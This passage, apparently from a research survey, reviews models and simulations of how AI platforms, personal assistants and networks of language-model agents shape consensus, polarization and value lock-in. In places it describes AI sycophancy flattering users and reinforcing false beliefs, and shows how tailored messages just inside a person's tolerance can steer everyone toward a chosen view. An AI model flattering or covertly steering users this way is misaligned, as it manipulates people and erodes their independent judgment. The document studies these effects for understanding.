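Through the prediction, Ann and Carla's last compromise continues to influence them. At β = 1, their anchors would move all the way to that compromise, as in the series of discussions that ended in consensus. A personal assistant has a similar role in the model by Tomašev and colleagues. They compare it to a stubborn person with a moving anchor, because its estimate of the user's values follows the user's own past.

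ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls this loop a primary driver of the unexplained homogenization that researchers observe in networks. The model doesn't support so strong a claim. In the example, the gap hardly changes unless people take a large part of their starting position from the platform, and even at β = 0.9 they don't fully agree. The model better supports the conclusion that checking an AI for accuracy and political balance would miss this effect, since the AI here passes both checks.

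The platform also connects people who have no contact with each other. In an example from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's summary, someone looks at five products and then buys a laptop. A stranger who looks at the same five the next day will probably see that laptop recommended. In the model, the platform observes only some people and predicts the average of their views for everyone else. A person who ignores all their acquaintances but gives some weight to the prediction is therefore influenced by strangers. As β approaches 1, this influence is enough to bring even such people into the consensus.

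Accurate predictions can also strengthen a deliberate manipulation. Suppose all three friends start at 0, and the platform always shows Ann content for someone at 1. Ann's β is 0.5, and Carla doesn't use the platform. If Ben doesn't use it either, Carla ends at 0.02, because some of Ann's shift reaches her through Ben. If Ben has a β of 0.9 and receives only accurate predictions, Carla ends at 0.06. The predictions preserve Ben's small shift from one discussion to the next, so it builds up. Wu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for networks in which everyone is connected to everyone else.

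### When evidence goes round in a loop

In the models above, people change their views but never become more or less sure of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) also models how confident people are in their views, so a population can become certain of something false.

In the model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person measures it again with some random error. A belief consists of a best estimate and a precision, which is higher the more certain the belief is. To combine two independent pieces of evidence, one should average the estimates, weighted by their precision, and add the precisions. People combine their own measurements with the AI's answer this way, and the AI combines everyone's beliefs this way. However, the AI counts only a fraction λ₁ of each person's precision, and each person counts only a fraction λ₂ of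 the AI's.

They mistakenly treat evidence as independent. Suppose Ben's measurements happen to come out too high. The AI learns from Ben, so its answer rises a little. Ben takes the answer as independent confirmation, even though it partly reflects his own opinion. Everyone else also becomes more confident in the higher estimate, and the AI then learns from all of them. Qiu and colleagues call this double counting.

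Suppose Ben passes one unit of precision to the AI, where it counts as λ₁ units. Each of the N − 1 people then adds λ₁λ₂ to their own precision, so after one loop the unit has become (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this number is below 1, the influence of old evidence fades as new measurements arrive, and everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is above 1, old evidence gains weight with every loop. At 1.1, one unit becomes about 117 after 50 loops. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so the old evidence outweighs them, and chance events in the first few rounds determine the result.

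Qiu and colleagues prove that people find the truth with probability 1 when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and with probability 0 when it is greater. In all 15 of their numerical runs at 1.1, the group settled on a false value. With 100 people and one AI, the expression exceeds 1 if λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1, so lock-in follows even if each side discounts the other's confidence by almost 90%.

Qiu and colleagues warn in a footnote against concluding that tiny amounts of trust are enough for lock-in among a million people, because trust tends to fall as a group grows. A poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. Lock-in also depends on how the AI pools beliefs. If it adds up everyone's confidence, the total grows with the number of users. If it only averages their confidence, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out, and lock-in requires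 λ₂ to be greater than 1, which means people would have to trust the AI's evidence more than their own.

Evidence from outside the loop could also prevent lock-in. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions, but leave open how strong these forces are. An AI that can prove a theorem or run an experiment doesn't have to rely on what its users believe. The loop would also break if people could subtract their own contribution from the AI's answer, but they have no practical way of knowing how much they contributed. The paper's simulations with language models reproduce the convergence, while its analysis of real chat logs only partly supports the hypothesis.

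Most of these safeguards work less well for values, because few experiments can settle whether loyalty matters more than honesty. But less of the theorem applies to values too, since a group can't lock in a false belief about a question that has no true answer. The growth in confidence does carry over. If we treat people's experiences of what makes life go well as the measurements, a population above the threshold would become far surer of its values than those experiences justify, and later experience would hardly change them. Those values would depend on chance events early on, so the same society could end up equally sure of different ones if it started again.

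## Models with AI that adapts to each user

An AI that gives everyone the same message pulls all its users towards one position. A personal assistant can instead tailor each message to what the user already thinks. Michaud and Jansson's two-group model helps show when this divides a population. In the model, views run from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, and all members of a group hold the same view.

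### Rewriting for senders and tailoring for readers

A chatbot that knows a user's views can tailor its summary of a debate to that user, whereas a writing assistant changes a message before it reaches any particular reader.

Suppose the groups hold opinions of 0.2 and −0.2 and are fully mixed, so both hear equally from everyone. If a writing assistant doubles the strength of every message, people post 0.4 and −0.4. Both groups still hear the same mixture, which averages 0, so both move towards 0. Other kinds of rewriting might move the groups in the same direction, as the shared edits do in the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues. But no rewriting can move fully mixed groups further apart, because both receive identical input.

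Tailoring gives the two groups different input. The AI delivers a blend of the general mixture, with weight 1 − τ, and the reader's own view, with weight τ. If τ is 0.6, the group at 0.2 receives 0.12 and the other group receives −0.12. The model also amplifies weak messages. People move towards tanh(gh), where h is the delivered message and g is the gain of the channel. This S-shaped function is close to gh for weak messages and stays between −1 and 1. If g is 2, a message of 0.12 moves readers towards about 0.24. That is more extreme than their own 0.2, so the groups move apart even though they hear from the same people.

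### When a split starts and when it lasts

Suppose the groups are at p and −p, both close to neutral. The general mixture averages 0, so the first group receives τp, which has a force of about gτp. The group moves outwards if this is more than p, and the other group does the same on its side. A split therefore grows when

gτ > 1.

If both groups are at p, the mixture is also p, and so is every tailored message, whatever the value of τ. The groups move away from neutral together when g > 1. Since τ is at most 1, any AI that can start a split can also start a shared drift to one side, and the drift is usually faster. With g at 2 and τ at 0.6, a small shared lean grows at five times the rate of a small split.

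For this reason, a split may not last. With g at 2, two opposed resting positions appear once τ exceeds 0.5. At τ = 0.55, they are about 0.5 and −0.5. If an event nudges both groups upwards, the mixture they hear also moves up and pushes them further, until the lower group crosses neutral and both end near 0.96. Opposed groups can withstand such a nudge only if they are more than about 0.71 from neutral, where the S-curve is so flat that a shift in the message hardly changes its force. This requires τ to be above 0.623. Even then, agreement on either side is also stable, so the outcome depends on where the groups start.

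An assistant that rewrites messages before they are sent can contribute to a split if people hear more from their own group. Let η be the share of the difference between the groups that remains in what they hear, from 0 for full mixing to 1 for complete separation. Without tailoring, a split starts when gη, multiplied by the factor by which the assistant strengthens weak messages, exceeds 1. If g is 2 and η is 0.4, unedited messages give 0.8, so no split starts. An assistant that makes weak messages 1.5 times as strong raises this to 1.2, which is enough. People's own preference for information that fits their views also adds to the effect of tailoring, so less tailoring is needed to start a split.

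If the gain g is 1, even complete tailoring cannot start a split. Michaud and Jansson do not estimate g from data, and they caution that τ cannot be observed directly on a platform. Their model also has only two groups, so it cannot produce fragmentation. Some evidence suggests that tailoring matters most when the AI takes sides. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) used language models to simulate both people and their AI. Giving the AI a profile of its user increased its influence when it was told to agree or disagree with that user.

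### An assistant that learns its user's values

With complete tailoring and a gain of 1, an AI would return each person's own view unchanged. A real assistant's picture of its user is always somewhat out of date, however, and this matters if the user needs to change. Tomašev and colleagues study this problem for values. In symbols, their model with its four forces is:

V(t+1) = V(t) + noise + c(N − V) + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

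M(t+1) = M(t) + r(V − M)

V is the person's values, N is the average of their neighbours' values, M is the assistant's estimate of V, and E is the values that current conditions reward. The number c is the strength of social influence, α is the assistant's pull, w is the person's own learning from experience, and r is the assistant's learning rate. The researchers call α "alignment strength", and it corresponds to AI reliance in the earlier models. Their standard simulation has 1,000 people, each with an assistant. It represents each person's values with 60 numbers, 40 for matters that concern the whole society and 20 for matters that concern only the person's group. By default, α and r are 0.1, and c and w are 0.05.

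Suppose the rewarded values shift steadily by v per step. Eventually the person and the assistant move at the same speed, each at a fixed distance behind. The assistant closes a share r of its distance from the person in each step, so it trails by v/r and pulls the person back by αv/r. The person's own learning must make up for this pull and also cover the distance v. This means that w × lag = v + αv/r, so

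lag = (α + r)/(r w) × v.

Without the assistant's pull, the lag is v/w, or 20v at the default setting. The default assistant doubles it to 40v. An assistant that learns five times as fast reduces the lag to 24v, and one that learns at a tenth of the default rate increases it to 220v. If everyone faces the same conditions, social influence does not change the path of the population's average, so it does not reduce the average lag.

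Tomašev and colleagues prove that any fixed pull above zero makes people worse off while conditions drift. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the assistant learns only from its user's past, and so never tells the user about new conditions. Telling the user about them would in effect raise w. They also consider the opposite case, in which the assistant filters what its user sees of the world. If the assistant's estimate of the user's values replaces half of the signal from current conditions, the default lag rises from 40v to 90v.

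### Recovery from a sudden change

In another set of simulations, Tomašev and colleagues suddenly changed which values were rewarded. They then counted the steps until the population's average payoff, which depends on how well people's and assistants' values fit the conditions, returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and the time rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and r was below 0.1. In an extreme case, people with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with α at 0.5 were still badly adapted when the run ended, 120 steps after the change. This second group kept using their assistants throughout because the assistants still matched them.

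The researchers call this value lock-in, but their stability proof implies that it is a delay, because people always recover if conditions stop changing after the shock. With r and w at their defaults, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 31 steps with α at 0.1 and every 89 steps with α at 0.5. Once people have settled, the assistant's estimate equals their values and exerts no pull, so the assistant doesn't change where they end up. In practice, a long delay could still amount to lock-in if conditions kept changing before people caught up.

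One remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull whenever people's values are far from those that conditions reward. In the simulations, this let people move away from their old values, but the assistant's outdated estimate of their values later pulled them partway back unless the assistant also learned faster. The assistant would also have to know which values conditions reward, and the researchers concede that a real system could use only indirect signals of this.

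Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, could hide the problem. In the model, the probability that a person uses the assistant is exp(−5(1 − s)d²), where d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's estimate of them, and s is the degree of sycophancy. At a distance of 0.3, people use the assistant 64% of the time if s is 0 and 91% of the time if s is 0.8. They therefore leave more tasks to an assistant that acts on outdated values. This extra use doesn't change their own values, because the model's pull α does not depend on how often people use the assistant. The model therefore probably understates the effect of sycophancy.

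### Groups living under different conditions

If conditions consistently reward a value of 1 in one group and −1 in another, the groups settle at w/(w + 2c) and its negative, which are 0.33 and −0.33 at the default settings. Social influence brings the groups closer together than their conditions alone would. In the extreme form, which Tomašev and colleagues call "normative mode collapse", everyone holds the average of what the different groups need. Personal assistants don't contribute to this convergence, because their pull again disappears once people settle.

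Assistants do affect where the groups settle if developers build in values of their own. Suppose these values are neutral, at 0, and the assistant gives them as much weight as its user's values. The groups then settle at 0.25 and −0.25. Without contact between them, they would settle at 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and −1.

Assistants could have a similar effect by learning from one another's output. If they learn so fast that they all hold the average of the two groups' values, each pulls its user towards 0. Two groups that never meet would then settle at 0.33 and −0.33, the same values that ordinary contact would have produced. These figures are calculations from the paper's equations, but they show that it would be hard to tell from people's values alone whether people or machines had made them more alike.

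### Where the best values come from

Values in the basic model have a single stable endpoint only because the environment supplies one. The values it rewards, E, are assumed to be the best ones for a person to hold. But a society can reward bad values. A dictatorship may reward obedience, and an assistant that preserved a user's older belief in civil rights would then count as a harmful drag in the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish beneficial from harmful change, and that attachment to past preferences may sometimes protect people.

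People also shape the conditions they live under. In an extension of the model, institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate κ, while outside forces such as technology push in their own direction. With κ at 0.05, conditions change at one-half the speed of the outside push when people have no assistants, and at one-third when they have the default assistants. When people's values change more slowly, institutions do too, which gives people less reason to change. The researchers call this "double stagnation".

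Without an outside push, people, assistants and institutions in the same equations only adjust to one another, much as in French–DeGroot averaging, so they can settle on any shared value. That value is a weighted average of their starting positions, with weight 1 for people, α/r for assistants and w/κ for institutions. For example, suppose everyone has long held a value of 0.2 when a social movement raises people's values to 0.8, while assistants and institutions remain at 0.2. Without assistants, values settle at 0.5. With the default assistants they settle at 0.4, and with assistants that learn at a tenth of the default rate, at 0.25. The assistants thus permanently change the outcome. Whether personal AI only delays a change in a society's values or also alters the outcome may therefore depend on how far the society itself determines what it rewards.

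The simulations use a fixed population in which nobody grows up or dies, so Tomašev and colleagues consider their long-run results reasonable only within a generation. This limit is important because much of the lasting change in values seems to come from the young.

### Feeds that favour similar people

Platforms adapted to their users before chatbots did, by choosing whose posts each person saw. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) added this kind of selection to the Deffuant model, in which people meet in pairs. The modified model picks one person at random, then a partner with a probability proportional to d^(−γ), where d is the difference between their views and γ is the strength of selection. When γ is 0, every partner is equally likely. When γ is 1, someone whose view is 0.1 away is four times as likely to be picked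 as someone 0.4 away, and when γ is 1.6, about nine times as likely.

Selection increased the number of groups in simulations with 500 people. With the confidence bound ε at 0.35, the population reached consensus without selection but split in some runs once γ reached 1.3. With ε at 0.32 and γ at 1.6, it nearly always formed two camps. The measure gives little weight to small groups, so it can show consensus even when ε is well below the 1/2 needed for complete agreement. Starting with a gap in the middle of the scale made consensus even harder to reach.

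Selection also made opinions take much longer to settle, even when they reached consensus. Sîrbu and colleagues found that, with ε at 0.4, the settling time grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so raising γ from 1 to 1.6 made it about fifty times longer.

Later results are more mixed. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* adds mass media to the model and starts it from a real Twitter network of Italians arguing about footballers taking the knee at the EURO 2020 tournament. In those simulations, selection by similarity reduced polarization. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) also lets content creators adapt to their audiences. A recommender that only maximizes users' satisfaction drives creators into clusters. One that also accounts for a user's wider social network produces fewer clusters but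 satisfies users less.

### Messages just inside the bound

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can present a view that nobody in the population holds. The five people from the Hegselmann–Krause example can show what this makes possible. The numbers are calculated for this illustration, not taken from a published study.

The bound ε is again 0.2, but each user's average in each round also includes one message from an AI if that message is within the bound. An echoing AI repeats the user's current view. A moderating AI presents a view 0.19 closer to 0.5 than the user's own, or 0.5 itself once the user is near enough.

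| Round | Views with the echoing AI | Views with the moderating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1 |
| 1 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.5, 0.93, 0.97 | 0.10, 0.13, 0.5, 0.87, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.5, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.17, 0.18, 0.5, 0.82, 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.5, 0.70, 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The echoing AI leaves the same three groups that would have formed without it. The moderating AI unites everyone, and it could stop after four rounds because by then the outer pairs listen to the person in the middle and will reach agreement without its help. An AI that simply told everyone 0.5 would have failed because the four outer people would have ignored it. The method doesn't favour moderation, since all five people would end at 0.9 if the AI drew them towards it in the same small steps.

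Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, prove a similar result for a model in which a message's influence falls gradually with its distance from a person's view. Views run from −1 to 1, and the aim is to bring everyone to 1. In one version, broadcasting a message of 0.5 brings everyone to 0.5, but broadcasting 0.9 to people who start at 0 leaves them at about 0.05. Messages tailored to each person's current view bring everyone to 1, wherever they start. Someone at 0 receives a message of about 0.35, and someone at 0.5 receives one of about 0.68. If the sender doesn't know how open people are, assuming the narrowest plausible range still works, but more slowly. The strong broadcast fails partly because, oddly, a message that people reject in this model pulls them towards 0 instead of leaving them where they are.

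Personal messages make it much easier to steer people's opinions. In *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014), a strategic participant states one public opinion in each of ten rounds to bring as many people as possible into a target range. Finding the best sequence was extremely difficult even for a very small group. In the model by Grünter and colleagues, the best message depends only on the reader's current view and openness, so an assistant could work it out for each user separately.

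### Chatbots that make people surer

In these models, an AI that echoes people's views leaves those views where they are, but a sycophantic chatbot may also make people more certain of them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models one person talking to such a chatbot and finds that it can lead even someone who weighs evidence perfectly into a false belief. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, put such users in a network where they also influence one another. Their model measures a person's belief in a false claim by its log odds, H, which is 0 at even odds and positive when the person leans towards the claim.

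In a symmetric version of their equation, without other people, H changes at the rate aH − sinh H. The term aH pushes belief further in the direction it already leans, while sinh H pulls it back, more strongly the more extreme the belief. If a is 1 or less, everyone returns to even odds. If a is 2, people settle at about 2.18 or −2.18, either 90% sure that the claim is true or 90% sure that it is false, depending on which way they first leaned.

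Suppose two people with opposite leanings also talk to each other, which pulls each person's log odds toward the other's at an added rate of J times the difference between them. When J is 0.2, they keep disagreeing, and each is about 85% sure. When J is between about 0.34 and 0.5, they can still stay on opposite sides, but a small nudge sends both to the same side, much as in the model by Michaud and Jansson. Above 0.5, they cannot stay on opposite sides. When they agree, both are again 90% sure, so talking to each other ends their disagreement but leaves them overconfident.

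Ghosh and colleagues study how a network might recover from a false belief. They make some of its best-connected members "teachers", who ignore their neighbours and move steadily towards the truth. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, the population left the false belief only when it had teachers. If the teachers also start deep enough in the false belief, a few who change quickly bring the network out of it sooner than many who change slowly. The paper describes the recovery as tipping from one stable state to another, but the settings listed for its first simulations don't meet its condition for two stable states. In those simulations, the teachers seem to pull the population away from its only stable state, and it might return if they stopped.

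These results also depend on the assumption that chatbots reinforce what people already think. But in the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chatting with an AI if anything brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. The teachers are also useful only because they are heading towards the truth. In a dispute about values, under the same equations, a few stubborn, well-connected people could lead everyone else to whatever position they chose.

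## Simulations with language models in place of people

In the mathematical models, the modeller has to specify how a person responds to a message. In simulations with language models, a copy of a model, called an agent, stands in for each person, reads what others have written and replies.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, ran 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as agents. They told each agent to start for, against or neutral on a topic such as euthanasia, veganism or Bitcoin. In each of 80 rounds, every agent read its own last statement and those of its neighbours in a network, then wrote a new one. The researchers also told agents how much weight to give their own view, either 60% or 80%. A separate language model scored every statement from −3 to 3, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to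 1. Because they had set the weights and starting views, they could compare each run with the French–DeGroot prediction.

### Agreement on the model's own view

The agents typically reached consensus. Over 315 runs, the standard deviation of their final views averaged only 0.083. The average was 0.165 in another 108 runs whose prompts gave no numerical weights.

The time that disagreement took to halve closely matched the prediction of averaging theory, which is ln 2/(−ln|λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is an eigenvalue of the influence matrix. If λ₂ is 0.9, disagreement should halve in about 6.6 rounds.

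But the theory failed to predict what the agents would agree on. When the researchers sorted final views into for, neutral and against, the French–DeGroot prediction was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. In 150 further runs on Bitcoin and veganism, the researchers gave one side a large majority at the start. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could still turn against it. The agents leaned in favour of veganism.

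Both results would make sense if each agent's statements also drifted slightly towards a view the language model had picked up in training. This pull would work like the fixed AI voice in the earlier model. With a weight of 2% per round, the starting views would keep only about a fifth of their influence after 80 rounds. The effect on the speed of agreement would be smaller. With λ₂ at 0.9, disagreement would halve in about 5.5 rounds instead of 6.6. Yazici and colleagues did not fit such a rule, so this is only one possible explanation. If it is right, the group has a single endpoint on each topic, but that endpoint comes from the language model and is weak evidence about the society the agents are supposed to represent.

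Results should then differ on a topic about which the model has no opinion. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five agents spend 20 rounds discussing what kind of person an invented character called "Noah" is. For four of the five language models they tried, the agents' views largely followed the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The estimated stubbornness was low, between 0.02 and 0.18 on average, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their opening statements. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) also found that opinion change across a simulated population was often comparable to that in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

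Yazici and colleagues fixed the influence weights in advance, whereas He and colleagues had an easier test because they estimated the weights from the same discussions they wanted to explain. This gave them at least 20 adjustable numbers to fit 95 observations.

### Beliefs that leave the starting range

Groups of language models sometimes end up outside the range of their starting views, which cannot happen when people only average their views, with or without stubbornness. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) arranged three agents in a ring and asked them to diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. In each of five rounds, every agent read one neighbour's answer and revised its own. In one run on a COVID case, the probability that the agents gave to the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's starting probability.

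The probability of the correct diagnosis went more than 0.1 beyond the starting range in 77% of runs with Llama 3.1 70B, and in about 25% with Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu propose that each agent has a hidden anchor, a fixed belief that keeps pulling on its answers and may differ from its first answer. They tested this by fitting their hidden-anchor model to two runs of a case and predicting the third. For Llama, the hidden-anchor model explained 44% of the variation in how answers changed, compared with about 5% for averaging. It did no better than averaging for Qwen3 and much worse for gpt-oss, so the evidence for hidden anchors comes almost entirely from one language model on one task.

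The agents also gave each other reasons, and as in the model by Mäs and Flache, a new argument can move a view beyond anyone's starting point. This can happen in human discussion groups too, so averaging can't fully describe discussion among either people or language models. Leaving the starting range doesn't indicate accuracy either, since Llama's groups moved the most but reached the correct diagnosis in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the others.

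### How the choice of model changes the outcome

Cau and colleagues had 100 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. Half started strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing, on a seven-point scale. In each debate, one agent accepted, rejected or ignored another's argument. Accepting it moved the agent's score one step toward the other's view, and rejecting it moved the score one step away. The researchers also varied the number of links between the two sides.

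Llama 3.2 3B agents moved from the extremes towards agreement, fastest on networks with many links between the two camps. On the most segregated network, they ended up scattered across several positions. Gemma 3 4B agents stayed in two equal camps for all 100 rounds on every network. Whether the simulated society moved towards agreement, fragmented or stayed polarized therefore depended on the language model as well as the network.

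Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. Gemma agents began to change their views when the researchers told them what their neighbours thought. When Llama agents were told the same and 10% of them strongly agreed at the start, "agree" became the most common answer on every network except the most segregated. This fits earlier evidence that such models accept positive statements more readily than negative ones.

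Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured how much peer disagreement it takes to change an agent's answer. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had answered yes or no to a question and that a certain percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite, then asked for a final answer. How often it switched followed an S-shaped curve, with almost no switching when few peers disagreed and much more once disagreement passed a threshold.

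The threshold depended on the wording. On questions about what the model "valued", such as the moral principles behind green energy, it switched from yes to no half the time when 85% of peers disagreed, and from no to yes when 63% did. On questions about its feelings, those figures were 63% and 93%. GPT-4o mini switched when only 40–50% disagreed. The prompt had only told the model what it had said before. The model had never held the value, although its reluctance to give up a yes may look like the human tendency to hold on to values.

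Thresholds like these can preserve disagreement that averaging would remove. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert put 100 agents on ten different networks and asked whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. On this question, agents who said yes switched at about 55% opposition, while those who said no switched only at about 95%. When 20% of agents started with yes, every run ended in consensus, usually after four or five rounds. When 20% started with no and every agent could see all the others, the agents never reached consensus, because the minority faced about 80% opposition and the majority about 20%, both below the level needed to change their answers.

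Consensus returned in every run on a lattice, where each agent saw only its 19 nearest neighbours. Part of the reason may be that a few minority agents happened to be surrounded almost entirely by opponents, but that can't be the whole explanation, since two other networks with 19 contacts per agent never reached consensus.

### Societies with different personalities

In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of a social media platform where agents, usually 100 per simulation, posted, replied and followed one another for 30 rounds. Prompts gave each agent a level for each of five personality traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism. Bin Tareaf also asked agents privately for their opinions, which could differ from what they posted.

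In a typical run with highly agreeable agents, 98 of the 100 ended on the same side of the gun control debate. With highly neurotic agents, the split was 51 to 49. The agreeable agents also moved further from neutral and rarely argued with opponents. Only 25 of their 598 replies went to agents on the other side, compared with 72 of 435 in the baseline society. Societies whose members had similar personalities also ended with less varied opinions, but more of their links were between agents on the same side. Removing the feed's preference for similar opinions changed these results very little, so the feed alone doesn't explain the separation.

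Across six topics, the mix of personalities accounted for 53% of the variation in how spread out opinions were, and the topic accounted for 12%. The mix of personalities had the least effect when the topic was immigration.

These results may reflect how a language model acts out words like "agreeable" more than how agreeable people behave. One set of simulations matched the average and spread of traits in a survey of 320,128 people. Opinions in these simulated societies ended up much less varied than in the artificial baseline, whereas real people with those traits are still divided over gun control after discussing it for far longer.

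### An authority that learns from its followers

Qiu and colleagues used language models to illustrate their theory of lock-in, in which an AI and its users mistake each other's opinions for independent evidence. GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics and starting views came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each round, the authority read all 100 statements and combined them into one. The agents treated it as an expert and revised their own statements according to the level of trust set in the prompt. Another model then scored each statement from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 represented the two most extreme positions on the topic.

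One of the four topics was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring when she was ill. The agents' views started in two separate peaks and averaged about 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all the agents were close to 0.9. The other topics also ended near 0.9 or 0.1, and this pattern held across eight runs.

The agents' agreement is unsurprising, because they were all copies of one model, kept reading the same statement, and never heard from one another or received new evidence. Their agreement on an extreme is more informative, since averaging would have put them near the middle. Qiu and colleagues point out that language models favour popular beliefs, so a slight early majority may have grown. The model's own leanings could also have pulled all the agents to one end, as seems to have happened in the experiments by Yazici and colleagues.

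If the authority amplifies small majorities, a society's endpoint depends on its history, whereas a strong leaning in the model would produce much the same endpoint whatever people thought at first. Running one topic many times from an evenly divided start would help to distinguish these explanations, because only amplification would make some runs end near 0.1 and others near 0.9.

The simulation doesn't test the theorem's threshold for lock-in either, because "high trust" in a prompt has no numerical value. And because the agents receive no new evidence, it can't show that their final views would be hard to change. Qiu and colleagues call for simulations in which agents receive evidence as well as advice.

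### Comparisons with human groups

Two studies have compared language models with recorded human discussions, and in both the models agreed more than the people did. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each language-model agent started from one participant's answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups using a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with ordinary words, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

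Shao also ran the original puzzle with the agents' messages hidden from one another. In chat mode, the share of groups reaching full agreement fell to 31%, so most of the agreement had come from the discussion. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups still agreed, so most of the agreement there came from one model solving the same puzzle several times rather than from agents influencing one another.

In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared people with language models on contested topics. They recorded 2,788 people in the United States discussing 107 topics in groups of four, and gave each person a language-model counterpart with the same background and opening opinion. The spread of private opinions within a group, measured on a six-point scale, fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among Llama 3.1 8B agents, which reacted too strongly to their partners' views. After further training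 on human discussions, the agents' spread fell by only 0.06. Developers can therefore largely correct excessive agreement, at least in half-hour discussions. Nobody has comparable human data for discussions of 200 rounds.

Even if simulations matched people's average level of agreement, they would still differ from people in other ways. Starnini and colleagues warn that language models can reproduce average differences between social groups while understating the variety within each group. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the network did not affect cooperation between language models the way it typically does between people. Simulated consensus is therefore weak evidence that people would agree. Simulated deadlock is also weak evidence that people would stay divided, because Gemma's two camps disappeared when the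 prompt changed.

### When agents speak for people

The same results are direct evidence about groups of AI agents, which may come to negotiate or vote on people's behalf. Suppose 20 people ask their assistants, all built on one language model, to agree on a euthanasia policy. If the assistants behaved like the agents in the experiments by Yazici and colleagues, the policy would depend more on the model than on what the 20 people wanted. However, those agents were free to change their positions, and an assistant with firm instructions to represent its user might keep its position for longer. Most of the simulations also used small or older models, so developers would need to repeat them with the models that people use.

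Agents can also influence the people they work with. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language-model agents played a game in which they described things to one another. Once a third or more of the players were agents, people moved towards the agents' way of describing things more than the agents moved towards theirs.

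## Experiments on how people influence one another

Experimenters can investigate which update rule people follow by recording someone's view, showing them what others think and then asking again. Any change in their view narrows down the possible rules, and the models then indicate whether a society of such people would agree, split or fragment.

### Following the majority or weighing the evidence

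Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, tested whether people simply follow those around them or work out how much independent evidence lies behind others' opinions. They ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at a leading university in Mexico City. Players in networks of seven guessed whether a hidden bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, or the reverse. Each received one private clue, which was right with probability 5/7. In each round they saw their neighbours' earlier guesses and guessed again, and a game lasted six rounds on average. Villagers could earn almost a day's wage by guessing correctly.

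A fully rational, or Bayesian, player would realize when two neighbours were repeating the same clue and count it only once. A naive player adopts the colour that was more common among themselves and their neighbours in the last round. The researchers call this DeGroot learning, but it is a majority rule, because players could only say yellow or blue and not how sure they were.

Averaging leads a well-connected network to consensus, but a majority rule can leave some people stuck. For example, three friends who all say blue, and who each have one other contact, will say blue forever even if all the outsiders say yellow, because each friend counts three guesses for blue, including their own, and one for yellow. In cases where a close-knit group like this agreed on the wrong color but Bayesians would have changed their minds, the villagers stayed stuck 94.6% of the time and the students 30.3%.

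Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian, with large standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The two groups differed in many ways besides education, so the experiment can't show why the students did better. When the researchers simulated naive learning on networks from Indian villages, with clues that were right 60% of the time, an average of 20–25% of people got stuck.

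A question about what is in a bag of balls has a right answer, while many questions of value may not. But people often learn about others' values in the same crude way, by seeing how they vote or whether they go to church. As a result, people could keep disagreeing when they would have converged if they had told each other how strongly they felt.

### How influence grows with numbers

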